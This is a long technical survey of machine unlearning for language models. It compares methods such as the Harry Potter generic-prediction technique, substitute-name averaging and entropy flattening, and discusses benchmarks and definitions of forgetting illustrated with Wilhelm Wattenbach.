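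To approximate what a model holds, they used YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts taken largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. They tested Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model they chose 200 facts that it knew confidently, then applied five unlearning methods. For each forgotten fact, they then searched the database for chains of up to three facts leading from its subject to its object. They asked the model whether each link was true, with "Unknown" as a third option, and kept the links it affirmed with enough confidence. Finally, OpenAI's o4-mini rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the remaining links supported the forgotten fact.

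The effectiveness of unlearning is the average relative fall in this rating:

(rating before − rating after) / rating before.

If the rating falls from 5 to 1 when the judge sees only the target fact, the score is 0.8. If it falls only to 3 when the judge also sees the supporting facts, the score is 0.4.

The researchers tried 40 combinations of model, method and training format. Counting the supporting facts lowered effectiveness by at least 20% in most of them, and by over 30% in more than half. Some of these percentages mean little because the method had hardly worked in the first place, as when a score fell 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007. In a more telling case, one method on Qwen scored 0.715 on the target facts alone and 0.516 with their support included. With different settings, it scored 0.963 and 0.941, but only about 61% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

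In one example, Llama was no longer confident after unlearning that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned the building. The judge inferred the forgotten fact from these two. That is a reasonable guess, but an architect can be known for work with a property company without having designed every building the company owns.

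In this test, the judge rather than the unlearned model puts the links together. The researchers found that the judge's ratings agreed well with those of three PhD students on 50 facts, and that it used only the links it was given. The results are good evidence that a determined questioner could recover many of the facts, but weaker evidence that the model would recover them unprompted.

Wang and colleagues try to work out which supporting facts to remove. They treat a chain of facts as only as strong as its weakest link. They search the model for chains, including some that pass through names found in its internal signals but not in its answers. They then look for sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, and choose the set in which the model has the lowest total confidence. In tests on relationships in the Harry Potter books, they report that this produces deeper forgetting than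 removing the target facts alone.

When a request is about a person, the method's preference for forgetting facts the model is less confident in can remove the wrong fact. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 that Wattenbach was born in Rantzau and 0.6 that Rantzau is in Holstein. To stop the model from inferring that he was born in Holstein, the method would make it forget where Rantzau is and keep the fact about Wattenbach, even though the request was about him.

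### Whose fact is it?

A developer can't easily avoid this by requiring the model to lose facts about Wattenbach and keep facts about other things, because most facts about a person also concern someone or something else. His birth in Rantzau is part of the village's history, and his chair at Heidelberg is part of the university's. Removing everything about Wattenbach therefore also removes some knowledge of the village and the university, and the request doesn't specify how much of that loss is acceptable.

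Choi and colleagues deal with this by choosing neighbours explicitly. Their targets were 20 people with very popular Wikipedia pages. For each target, they looked at people whose pages linked to the target's page and were linked from it, and chose the ten with the most viewed pages. Some people were chosen for more than one target, so there were 144 different neighbours. The team used GPT-4o to turn the pages into 15,651 questions to forget and 90,954 to retain.

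The retain questions greatly affected how much other knowledge the model kept. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NPO without them scored 89.7 out of 100 for forgetting but zero for retained knowledge, down from the original model's 51.2. With them, it scored 82.6 for forgetting and 46.6 for retained knowledge. The paper's own method, which also discourages the parameters from moving far from their original values, raised forgetting to 87.8 and left retained knowledge at 46.6.

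The choice of neighbours also shows why it is hard to separate what the model should forget from what it should keep. The researchers assume, for simplicity, that the forget set and the retain set don't overlap. Yet each neighbour's page must mention the target at least once, so some facts probably belong in both. If the target and a neighbour were married, the marriage would be in the forget set because of the target's page and in the retain set because of the neighbour's, and someone would have to decide whether the model should forget it. The neighbours are also all famous people, so the scores don't measure the effect on what the model knows about a village like Rantzau.

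Some requests cover only some of the facts about a person. *FAME*, the benchmark with the example of erased contact details, has 1,000 fictional actors and directors in five languages, each with exactly 20 facts, such as a birthplace, a notable award, a hobby and a telephone number. One version of the test uses entity-level requests, and the other uses instance-level requests.

One unlearning method raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. On a one-billion-parameter model, it did much worse at removing part of each biography (the instance-level task) than at removing whole people. After whole-person unlearning, the model's answers scored 91.1 for similarity to the correct ones on retained facts and 63.8 on forgotten facts. After instance-level unlearning, the scores were 75.3 and 77.2, so the method had not separated the two sets of facts at all. The corresponding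 scores for a reference model trained without the forgotten facts were 83.6 and 31.3. A three-billion-parameter model handled the two tasks about equally well, so the difficulty may depend on size or settings. FAME's facts are also unusually easy to separate because each one appears in a single question, whereas a real person's awards and employers are likely to appear in the same articles.

### An answer nobody can look up

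Once these choices are settled, checking an unlearned model against a retrained one is easy if the people are fictional. FAME trained a reference model by fine-tuning the same starting model on everything except the facts to be forgotten. When asked when the fictional Monica Hughes was born, the reference model answered 26 July 1984 instead of the correct date, 21 March 1987. It also made up a plausible Berlin address for a German actor. These answers show how a model behaves when it has learned what such biographies look like but not the particular facts.

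Nobody has that reference for a real person who appears in a large model's pretraining data. The difficulty grows with the person's fame. Suppose a developer removes every text that names Barack Obama. Most accounts of the 2008 US presidential election disappear, but some texts about John McCain remain, and the retrained model learns from them that McCain lost. If someone asks who won, its answer might be another Democrat's name, a description of the winner without a name, or "I don't know." A forget set that also included texts about the election could produce yet another answer. Each choice of forget set therefore has its own distribution of retrained models, and only retraining would show how any of them would answer.

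Choi and colleagues ran into this problem in their evaluation, and dropped the standard TOFU score because it needs a retrained model for comparison.

### Data that can be deleted and patterns that cannot

Bogen and colleagues trace many of these difficulties to a distinction between *observed* and *latent* information. Observed information is directly present in the training data. If an article gives Wattenbach's birthplace, for example, someone can find it and delete it before training. Latent information consists of patterns a model learns across many examples and can combine into something new. A model might learn from thousands of biographies which towns tend to produce German historians. No single document contains that pattern, so there is no document to delete. Retraining works directly on observed information, but its effect on latent information is hard to predict.

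They also distinguish *removal*, which takes the influence of data out of the parameters, from *suppression*, which keeps content out of the answers. They describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do.

1. **Suppressing an answer does not replace removing the data.** The parameters may still hold what the answers leave out. If a law required the removal of a training text, suppression would probably not be enough.
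2. **Removing the data does not reliably suppress the answer.** A developer can delete every text that contains a certain telephone number, and a model that has learned what telephone numbers look like may still produce it.
3. **A model is not the same as its outputs.** Suppose a developer retrains without one person's records, but keeps those of many similar people. A user enters the person's age and address and asks about their health. The model may combine these details with what it learned from the others and reveal something true.
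4. **An output is not the same as its use.** Someone can do harm with answers that look innocent, and nothing done to the parameters controls what people do with them.
5. **Unlearning has side effects.** Removing one set of facts may change the answers to questions that seem unrelated.

Mismatches 2 and 3 most weaken the idea that retraining makes a model forget a person. In the health example, the developer has done everything the definition requires, and the model still reveals a private fact about someone whose records it was never trained on. More generally, a user can supply removed knowledge again in a prompt.

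Retraining a model without a text guarantees that the text had no influence on the parameters, whatever the model later outputs. If a model retrained without the texts about Wattenbach still names Rantzau, it must have guessed, inferred the answer from other texts or picked it up from the prompt. Bogen and colleagues accept this part of the guarantee. They also say that removal may be necessary, though not sufficient, when the training data contains illegal material such as images of child sexual abuse.

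How useful this guarantee is depends on the complaint. A woman whose stolen letters ended up in a training set may object to any company using them. Retraining without the letters meets that objection, even if the model can still infer her home town. But if she wants the model to stop revealing to strangers where she grew up, the same retraining may not help.

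## What would a model say if it had never read about the entity?

A developer who has no retrained model can still try to estimate, token by token, what it would output. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) did this for the Harry Potter novels using Llama2-7b-chat, whose pretraining had taken more than 184,000 hours of processor time. Machine unlearning already aimed to match a model trained without the data, and they class their own technique as approximate unlearning. For every token in the novels, they estimated what a model that had never trained on the books would have predicted next, which they call the *generic prediction*.

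### Why lowering the probability fails

The obvious alternative is gradient ascent, which makes each token of the text less probable. Eldan and Russinovich illustrate what goes wrong with an example in which Harry Potter walks up to someone and says, "Hello. My name is", and the next word is "Harry". Anyone who knows English could predict that. Penalising the model for predicting it damages its grasp of "my name is" and does little to its knowledge of the books, and the same problem arises with most tokens in a novel.

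The second example is "Harry Potter's two best friends are". The original model gives almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". If the text continues with "Ron", each step of gradient ascent lowers Ron's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is Ron's current probability. The decrease at p = 0.99 is a fiftieth of the decrease at p = 0.5, so unlearning starts very slowly.

When the probability of "Ron" falls, "Hermione" becomes the most likely next word. In an example with invented numbers, the candidates to follow "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw" are "Ron" with a logit of 9, "Hermione" with 8.5 and "her" with 5. Their probabilities are about 62%, 37% and 1%. Lowering the logit of "Ron" to 5 raises the probability of "Hermione" to about 94%. This replaces one fact from the books with another, but unlearning requires a replacement that suits the sentence and doesn't come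 from the novels.

### Finding the words that belong to the books

Nobody knows how to subtract the books from a trained model, but adding more of them is easy. Eldan and Russinovich trained the model further on the novels, together with synthetic discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. The resulting *reinforced model* tends to complete "The scar on his" with "forehead", even when nothing else in the prompt suggests Harry Potter. Tokens whose logits rise during this extra training probably belong to the books, so the method marks them down:

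generic = baseline − α · ReLU(reinforced − baseline)

The baseline is the original model. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only rises count, and α sets the size of the penalty. Eldan and Russinovich used α = 5. With invented logits for the classroom sentence, the calculation is:

| Next token | Baseline | Reinforced | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 9 | 11 | 9 − 5 × 2 = −1 |
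| Hermione | 8.5 | 10 | 8.5 − 5 × 1.5 = 1 |
| her | 5 | 5 | 5 − 5 × 0 = 5 |

"Her" now has the highest score, and it becomes the token that the model should learn to predict.

The formula relies on the extra training to raise the score of every telltale token. Suppose the reinforced model has learned to predict the plot better, so it raises "Hermione" to 10 but leaves "Ron" at 9. The formula still lowers "Hermione" to 1, but "Ron" stays at 9 and becomes the label. Fine-tuning on that label would strengthen the association the model should lose. Eldan and Russinovich describe this case, and another in which the original model already gives the answer such a high probability that more training hardly changes its logits. Used alone, the formula had no effect on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are".

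### Renaming Harry

Their second idea was to rewrite the books. They gave GPT-4 random passages and had it list expressions peculiar to the novels, each with a generic substitute. Harry became Jon, Ron became Tom, Hogwarts became Mystic Academy and the game of Quidditch became Skyball. The dictionary had about 1,500 entries. They then ran the original model on the translated passages, so that its predictions were about a boy called Jon instead of Harry Potter.

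The translation causes a problem when a name is repeated. In "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", it would teach the model that a boy called Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich therefore excluded repeat uses of a term within a passage from training, and lowered the scores of substitutes for terms that had already appeared.

The full procedure combines both ideas by putting the predictions on the translated text in place of the baseline:

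generic = translated − α · ReLU(reinforced − translated)

The reinforced model still receives the original passage as input. This fixes the case where the first formula failed. Suppose that after the renaming, the original model gives Ron a score of 2, Hermione 1.5 and "her" 5, while the reinforced model gives them 9, 10 and 5. Ron's score is now 2 − 5 × 7 = −33 and Hermione's is −41, while "her" stays at 5, by far the highest of the three.

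Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the untranslated text, using the highest-scoring token at each position as the label. This trains the model to predict an ordinary continuation when the text contains the real names. In one passage the label for "Ron" is "her", and in "They directed their wands" the label for "wands" is "gaze". About 150 updates were enough and took roughly half an hour on four processors.

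### Forgetting a link

Changing the model's internal representation of "Harry" into that of "Jon" would have been simpler. Eldan and Russinovich reject this because the knowledge would survive under the other name, and a user could swap the names in a question and swap them back in the answer. They write that the model should forget the *link* between "Harry Potter" and "magic" or "Hogwarts". It may keep the name and everything it knows about magic, as long as the name no longer makes "magic" more likely.

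This framing is useful because it treats forgetting as a change in conditional probabilities, not in vocabulary. But the novels contain thousands of links, and most don't start with Harry. Breaking the links to his name doesn't necessarily break the others, such as the link between the spell "Alohomora" and unlocking doors, or between the bank Gringotts and a dragon.

The method also doesn't fully match the question. A model that had never trained on the *books* would still have read reviews of them, encyclopedia articles and news about the films, and would probably know who Ron is. Renaming Harry as Jon approximates a model that has never heard of Harry. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that their technique may remove more than the books, and suggest teaching the model the related material again.

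### What the tests found

Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with two "familiarity" scores. For the first, the model completed 300 prompts based on passages from the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 graded the completions, giving 1 for details unique to the series and 0.2 for typical themes, such as wizards, that the prompt hadn't mentioned. GPT-4 seemed unreliable at this, so they checked the final model's completions by hand. The second score was the total probability the model gave to telltale next tokens, averaged over 30 prompts.

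| Measure | Original model | After 120 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity in completions | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity in probabilities | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 0.577 | 0.557 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.744 | 0.724 |

Unlearning reduced the probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" from 22% to zero, and raised that of "the" from 9% to 57%. The altered model named Harry's two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon". Renaming without the reinforced model could match the altered model's familiarity scores, but it reduced general ability more, lowering the HellaSwag score to 0.54.

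After unlearning, the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and gave "Mudblood" as the wizards' insult for people with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich reply that a model could know these things without having read the books. That is a fair defence under their own question, since such a model might have learned them from Wikipedia. But the answers are failures if the model should know no more about Harry Potter than about a boy called Jon.

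Eldan and Russinovich do not compare the altered Llama with a model that had never trained on the books. In a second experiment, they added the books to the training data of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained on synthetic text, and then tried to make it unlearn them. The original Phi-1.5 was close to a model that had never trained on the books, so it could have served as the comparison. They present detailed results only for Llama because the results for the two models were similar.

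Eldan and Russinovich released the altered Llama and invited others to recover what it had forgotten. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, did so in fewer than a dozen trials. His blog post *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM* reports that the model did well at first, including when he asked for a story about a boy who lived under the stairs. But when he asked what a muggle is, it correctly answered that it is a non-magical person and said the word came from "the Harry Potter book series by Terry Pratchett". A model with no knowledge of the series would be unlikely to define the word correctly while misnaming the author.

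*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) has more examples of this kind. When asked which creature guards the vaults at Gringotts, the released model named a dragon, but placed it in "the Harry Roper series by T.L. Knighton". It also correctly answered that "Alohomora" unlocks doors, but assigned the spell to an invented series called "Magic for Good". Unlearning seems to have damaged the link between these facts and the series title, but left the facts linked to one another.

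In the same study, the researchers looked for passages the altered model still remembered. They cut the first four books into about 1,000 pieces and picked 188 on which the original and altered models behaved almost identically. They gave the altered model the first 200 words of each and sampled 20 continuations. GPT-4 rated 5.3% of the continuations at least 4 out of 5 for similarity to the real story. Because the researchers chose pieces where forgetting had probably failed, the rate across the whole series is probably lower.

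Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined the altered model most broadly, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They confirmed that familiarity fell sharply, by 77% in their test. But the model did about as well as the original on trivia questions, and slightly better when it had to write short answers. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) also reports that the altered model could still answer multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score favours the method, because a high score requires words specific to the books and the method trains the model to avoid them. A question with two options, by contrast, needs only an "A" or a "B". The team also found signs of latent knowledge, and side effects on related subjects such as English mythology.

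Under Eldan and Russinovich's own definition, the released model did not forget the books, because it matched the original at trivia and a model that had never read them would not. Their labels came from running prose, and the model learned to continue prose about Harry Potter in an ordinary way, but the definition covers every kind of prompt. This failure is not a fault in the definition, which was strict enough to show it.

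### From a wizard to a historian

Liu and colleagues adapted the method to real people, including Wilhelm Wattenbach. They start from a thought experiment in which Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau in 1819, might instead have been born in New York in 1923. A model that has no information about him should predict the next token as if either set of facts could be true.

Write x for the text so far, Y for the next token and e for one possible set of facts about him. The facts influence both what people write about Wattenbach and how the sentence continues, which makes them what statisticians call a confounder. A standard formula from causal inference removes their effect by averaging over them:

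p(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ p(Y | X = x, E = e) · p(E = e), with the sum running over all e.

The "do" means that someone sets the text to x from outside, so that x carries no information about which facts are true. A trained model contains only the real facts, so Liu and colleagues borrow the others from different people:

1. They replace Wattenbach's name in the passage with another, such as Paul Marston, and tell the model to complete a passage about Paul Marston.
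2. They record the model's probabilities for the next token.
3. Where the model expects the substitute name, they move that probability back to Wattenbach's name.
4. They repeat this with 20 names and average the results.
5. They fine-tune the model on Wattenbach's Wikipedia page until its own probabilities are close to the averages.

The third step corrects a fault in the Harry Potter method. Without this step, when Donald Trump was the substitute for Dany Robin, the model answered a question about Robin's birth name with "Donald Trump's birth name is Donald John Trump".

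The averaging matters even more. Suppose that three towns are possible and that the model, given three of the substitute names, produces these invented probabilities for "was born in 1819 in the town of":

| Name in the sentence | Berlin | Leeds | Siena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm Falk | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Paul Marston | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Giovanni Carbone | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Average | 33% | 33% | 33% |

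With Paul Marston alone, the model would learn that Wattenbach was probably born in Leeds, but with all three, no single birthplace would be most likely. Liu and colleagues also train on the full set of token probabilities, whereas Eldan and Russinovich keep only the most probable token. Suppose a model that had never read about Wattenbach would give Berlin 12% and every other town less. Training on the label "Berlin" pushes its probability well above 12%, so the unlearned model gives a false birthplace more probability than the model that had never read about him would.

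However, the average in the table also discards the clue in the name itself. "Wilhelm Wattenbach" looks German, so a model that had never seen the name would lean towards German towns. Only about a third of the 20 substitutes look German, and the rest include Italian, Greek and Swedish names. The average is therefore closer to the guess of a model that can't see the name than to the guess of one that sees it but doesn't know the man. Liu and colleagues kept this kind of clue when they replaced book titles. They changed *Shale Stories* to *Slate Tales*, because anyone may infer that a book with shale in its title is about shale.

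In theory, the method averages over everyone in the real population, but in practice GPT-4 made up the names because obscure ones worked better. The method also assumes that a sentence names the person before stating the fact, so it doesn't suit "Germany is the birth country of", where the missing word is the name.

### The Wikipedia Person Unlearning benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested the method on their Wikipedia Person Unlearning (WPU) benchmark, which includes Wattenbach. Each of its 100 people had a Wikipedia page with fewer than 2,000 views a month. The researchers left out celebrities and former US presidents because facts about such people appear in so many documents that removing those facts would damage the model. A later benchmark, *PRMU* (2026), does cover public figures. It includes 1,080 of them and is for models that handle both text and images.

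For each person in WPU, GPT-4 wrote 20 questions from the Wikipedia page. The researchers kept the questions that Llama2-7b-chat could answer without the page, and dropped anyone left with fewer than four, since a model can't unlearn facts it never learned. That left 476 questions about the people to be forgotten. The dataset also has 1,826 questions about subjects linked from their pages, such as Rantzau, and 493 about popular figures.

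An unlearning method should do well on five criteria. The model should give no correct information about the person, answer other questions correctly, respond sensibly, admit ignorance when it would otherwise invent facts, and resist two attacks designed to extract the answers. Imitating a model that had never read about the person doesn't require the fourth criterion, which also conflicts with some of the others, because a fluent made-up biography counts as a sensible response and as full protection of the person's privacy but fails the fourth.

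After unlearning with the researchers' reconstruction of the Harry Potter method, 49% of the model's answers about forgotten people indicated that information was unavailable, compared with 84% after their own method with 20 substitute names. One of the 100 people is Benedetto Varchi, a humanist, historian and poet. After the reconstructed method, the model described him as "a Swiss-Italian mathematician, physicist, and engineer" who lived from 1684 to 1743. With the improved procedure but only one substitute name, it described him as a Swiss-Italian physician. With 20 names, its answer was an apology for being unable to find anyone called Benedetto Varchi.

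The model can give replies such as "I don't know" even though nobody trained it to. Liu and colleagues explain that averaging flattens the probabilities so much that these replies can become the most likely, and that the model generalises this from encyclopedia text to questions.

On TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, the version with one name came closer to a retrained model than the version with 20 names did, but it was also more inclined to make things up. The retrained model and the one-name version both tended to favour particular answers strongly, while the 20-name version spread its probability more evenly.

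### When the ignorant answer is false

Language models often guess when they haven't learned a fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues explain such answers in two stages. Pretraining teaches a model what statements about birthdays look like, but no pattern connects a person to a date, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for that reply, so a model that guesses scores higher. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that a model also predicted wrong attributes for individuals missing from its training data.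 The model was less confident about them than about individuals it had seen, but a user who sees only a date can't tell.

In a Microsoft article also titled *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich defend their model's made-up answers on similar grounds. They attribute them to Llama2's tendency to invent answers about unfamiliar subjects rather than to unlearning. This is a good defence if the goal is to imitate a Llama2 that had never read about Harry Potter, since that model would make things up too.

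Invented answers are harder to defend when they concern a real person. An invented talking cat does no harm to Harry Potter, who is fictional. But *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that the released model, when asked about the series, answered that it was written not by J.K. Rowling but by Michael Morpurgo, another British children's author. Both are living people, and the answer is false about each. Someone who asks a developer to make a model forget them might well object if it starts giving them a different birthplace or profession. Some researchers count such answers against a method. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that identify people in photographs. It counts an answer as a hallucination if the model confidently names one wrong person, but not if the model offers two possible names or answers that it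 doesn't know.

Training the model to say "I don't know" avoids the false statement, but it doesn't imitate a model that had never read about the entity and would have guessed. If the developer instead trains it to give plausible alternatives, critics can also object that these only hide the true answer.

Even if false answers are acceptable, there may be no single answer to aim for. *Cascade* (2026) compares several methods on a TOFU question about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, who is a civil engineer. After unlearning with three of these methods, the models answered "bricklayer", "construction worker" and "software engineer". A model that had never read about the family might give any of these answers. "Software engineer" could be a guess or a remnant of "civil engineer", and the answer alone doesn't show which. For Wattenbach's father, researchers have no reference model and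 would have to rely on substitute names, so the probabilities would depend on which names they chose.

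## Can forgetting be defined as uncertainty about the entity?

To imitate a model that has no information about Wattenbach, a developer has to decide what that model would output, including which town it would rate as the most likely birthplace. A definition based on uncertainty seems to avoid this problem. It only requires that the model stop giving any town a higher probability than the others, so the developer doesn't have to choose a wrong town.

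Saying that a model is uncertain about Wattenbach's birthplace could mean several things. The model might spread its probability over many towns, and answer "Berlin" to one user and "Geneva" to the next. It might tell every user that it doesn't know. Or it might leave users no better informed than before they asked. A model can do one of these without the others. For example, a model that always replies "I don't know" puts all its probability on that one reply, and a model that names towns at random never says that it doesn't know.

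In *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, Hase uses the question of whether *Cowboy Carter* is Beyoncé's last album to illustrate the difference between uncertainty in a model's probabilities and uncertainty in its words. One model answers "Yes" with a probability of 95%. Another always answers "Yes, I am 95% sure of it". Both are equally uncertain, but a test that checks only the words would miss the first model's uncertainty, and a test that checks only the probabilities would miss the second's.

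### The entropy of a birthplace

The usual measure of spread is entropy. If the possible answers have probabilities p, their entropy is

H = −Σ p · ln p, with the sum running over all the answers.

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n possible answers are equally likely. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, use entropy to define unlearning. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and one of their examples is Wilhelm Wattenbach, "born in" and Rantzau. A model has unlearned the fact if

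H(object | subject, relation) in the unlearned model ≈ H(object | subject, relation) in a model trained without the fact.

The unlearned model's uncertainty about the town should equal that of a model that never learned it. This relaxes the retraining standard, since it compares the two models on only one number for each fact.

Sun and colleagues add a second sign of success. They say today's chat models tend to refuse a question when they lack the answer, so a refusal should be the most probable response to "Where was Wilhelm Wattenbach born?" A model that refuses nine times out of ten is predictable, so the entropy of its replies is low. Both conditions can therefore hold only if the entropy is measured over the possible towns alone.

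Wei and colleagues faced the same complication when they used the entropy of a model's choice between "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" to measure its confidence in a fact. A model that is certain of "Unknown" has zero entropy, just like one that is certain of "Yes". They therefore counted a fact as known only if the model chose "Yes" and the entropy was at most one bit (0.69 nats). They had also tried asking the model to state its confidence as a number, but the numbers were inaccurate.

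### Hiding a fact among others

Sun and colleagues want their definition to exclude *obfuscation*, which hides a fact by teaching the model competing false or irrelevant information. They picture a model's knowledge as a network of links. Obfuscation adds links from Wattenbach to other towns but leaves the link to Rantzau in place. Some of the probability moves to the other towns, so entropy rises, but Sun and colleagues expect it to stay lower than in a model that never learned the fact.

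Suppose, with invented numbers, that only four towns are possible:

| Model | Rantzau | Berlin | Hamburg | Geneva | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Obfuscated, with Berlin as the decoy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| Flat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The obfuscated model names Rantzau less than half the time. But suppose a user already knows that Wattenbach wasn't born in Berlin and offers the model only the other three towns. If their relative probabilities stay the same, Rantzau's probability rises to 0.45/0.55, or 82%. In the flat model, each of the three towns would have a probability of one third. Obfuscation therefore protects a fact only from people who can't rule out the decoys.

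The argument is weaker when there are many decoys. If Rantzau shares the probability equally with 99 other towns, the entropy is 4.6 nats, and ruling out one decoy barely lowers it. Sun and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning, and say that training on unlimited decoys would remove the knowledge. They object that nobody can supply enough decoys to cover every possible answer to an open question.

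### Flattening the answers

Their own method avoids open questions. Multiple-choice questions have only a few possible answers, so a developer can flatten all of them at once:

1. The developer has the model write 20 passages about the person.
2. The model turns each passage into multiple-choice questions, which gives 300 to 400 questions per person. Nobody needs to know the right answers.
3. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards giving every option the same probability.
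4. At the same time, the developer trains the model to keep its original probabilities on questions about 100 celebrities. Without this step, it could learn to answer all multiple-choice questions at random.

The third step minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For C options, the divergence from a flat distribution is ln C − H, where H is the entropy, so reducing the divergence to zero means raising the entropy to its maximum.

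Sun and colleagues tested the method on ten people from the Wikipedia person benchmark, including Wattenbach, and unlearned them two at a time. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared answer flattening with two methods they class as obfuscation, NPO and a version of Liu and colleagues' substitute-name method. Their probes were open questions, multiple-choice questions with five options, and yes-or-no questions.

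NPO did worst on open questions. It never made the model refuse, and it damaged the model's answers about other people. The table shows how the other two methods did.

| Measure | Original | Substitute names | Answer flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the true answer, open questions (out of 100) | 53.0 | 21.0 | 10.7 |
| Refusals, open questions | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
| Correct, multiple choice (chance is 20%) | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
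| Entropy, multiple choice (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Correct, multiple choice on linked subjects | 76.7% | 73.1% | 63.2% |

The refusal rate of 92.72% is surprising because the training questions contained no refusals. Sun and colleagues argue that the easiest way for a model to give flat answers to hundreds of questions about a man is to lose its knowledge of him. That is plausible, but the researchers also tuned the training to produce refusals. After each pass through the training questions, they prompted the model for a passage about the person and adjusted the learning rate to get a reply that it had no information. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 88.17%, but this required letting the training change more parameters.

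The flat multiple-choice answers are weaker evidence of forgetting than they look, because the method trains the model to give them. The yes-or-no questions are a fairer test. Their prompt included an instruction that the model must answer "Yes" or "No". The entropy of the flattened model's answers was about 0.65 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. The model said "Yes" to 78% of the 23 true statements, such as that Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, and to between 58% and 75% of the false ones, depending on the set. With so few true statements, the difference may be due to chance.

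The substitute-name method made the model answer "Yes" to all 545 statements about the people it was supposed to forget. On multiple-choice questions about one pair of people, it raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. It also damaged neighbouring knowledge, and the model placed the village of Rantzau in New York State. The flattened model correctly placed it in Schleswig-Holstein, although flattening harmed multiple-choice answers on linked subjects more than substitute names did.

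These results may understate how well substitute names work. In Liu and colleagues' test with 20 names, which used a different model and implementation, the model admitted ignorance far more often than the one here did. So whether the method counts as obfuscation may depend on how someone runs it, as one would expect if the boundary is a matter of degree.

### Flatter than ignorance

The definition's target is the entropy of a model trained without the fact. The published results include no such model, and Sun and colleagues instead judge success by how close the entropy comes to its maximum. The two targets are the same only if a model trained without the fact would assign equal probability to every option.

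A retrained model would probably favor some towns over others, since Wattenbach's name suggests a German one. Suppose it gives Berlin 0.5, Hamburg 0.3, and Rantzau and Geneva 0.1 each. Its entropy is 1.17 nats, so a uniform answer, at 1.39 nats, is more uncertain than the target. The uniform model also names the true town 25% of the time, compared with 10% for the retrained model. Sun and colleagues mention that "names may suggest nationalities", and count this among the "inevitable priors" that keep their model's answers from being quite random. Under their definition, though, the prior is part of the target, so a method that eliminated the prior would end up further from it.

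Matching the entropy exactly wouldn't be enough either. If a model gives Rantzau 0.5, Hamburg 0.3, and Berlin and Geneva 0.1 each, its entropy is also 1.17 nats. It passes the test even though Rantzau, the true birthplace, is its most probable answer, because entropy depends on the sizes of the probabilities and not on which towns they belong to. To exclude this case, the definition would have to compare the probability of each town, which again requires working out what probabilities an ignorant model would assign.

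### Uncertain about every word

Some researchers choose maximum entropy because they don't want to imitate a retrained model. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that a retrained model's behavior is unpredictable and that it is likely to make things up. They tested a model fine-tuned on TOFU without the authors to be forgotten. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they classed 74% of its answers about those authors as hallucinations. One answer described Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, a civil engineer, as a "renowned makeup artist". Yuan and colleagues worry that people may believe and spread such answers, which could force the person concerned to publish the true facts as a correction.

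Their target is a model with random parameters that has never been trained on anything. They treat its behaviour as random guessing, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The forget loss is the average, over all tokens in a question and its answer, of

KL(P || U) = ln K − H(P),

where P is the model's distribution for the next token, U is the flat distribution and K is the size of the vocabulary. The loss can't fall below zero, so training has a natural end point. Gradient ascent has none, because it can go on making a token less probable for ever, and this can wreck the model.

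Maximum entropy did well on 20 real people whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew in detail. On a scale from 0 to 1, forgetting rose from 0.30 to 0.93, while knowledge of 20 other people fell from 0.61 to 0.49. Gradient ascent, with training on a retain set, reached 0.90 for forgetting but cut knowledge of other people to 0.24. With NPO, the model's score on a general trivia test fell from 0.51 to zero, whereas maximum entropy kept it at 0.49. Maximum entropy also worked for repeated requests on TOFU, where Yuan and colleagues removed a tenth of the authors at a time, nine times in a row, and the model remained useful throughout.

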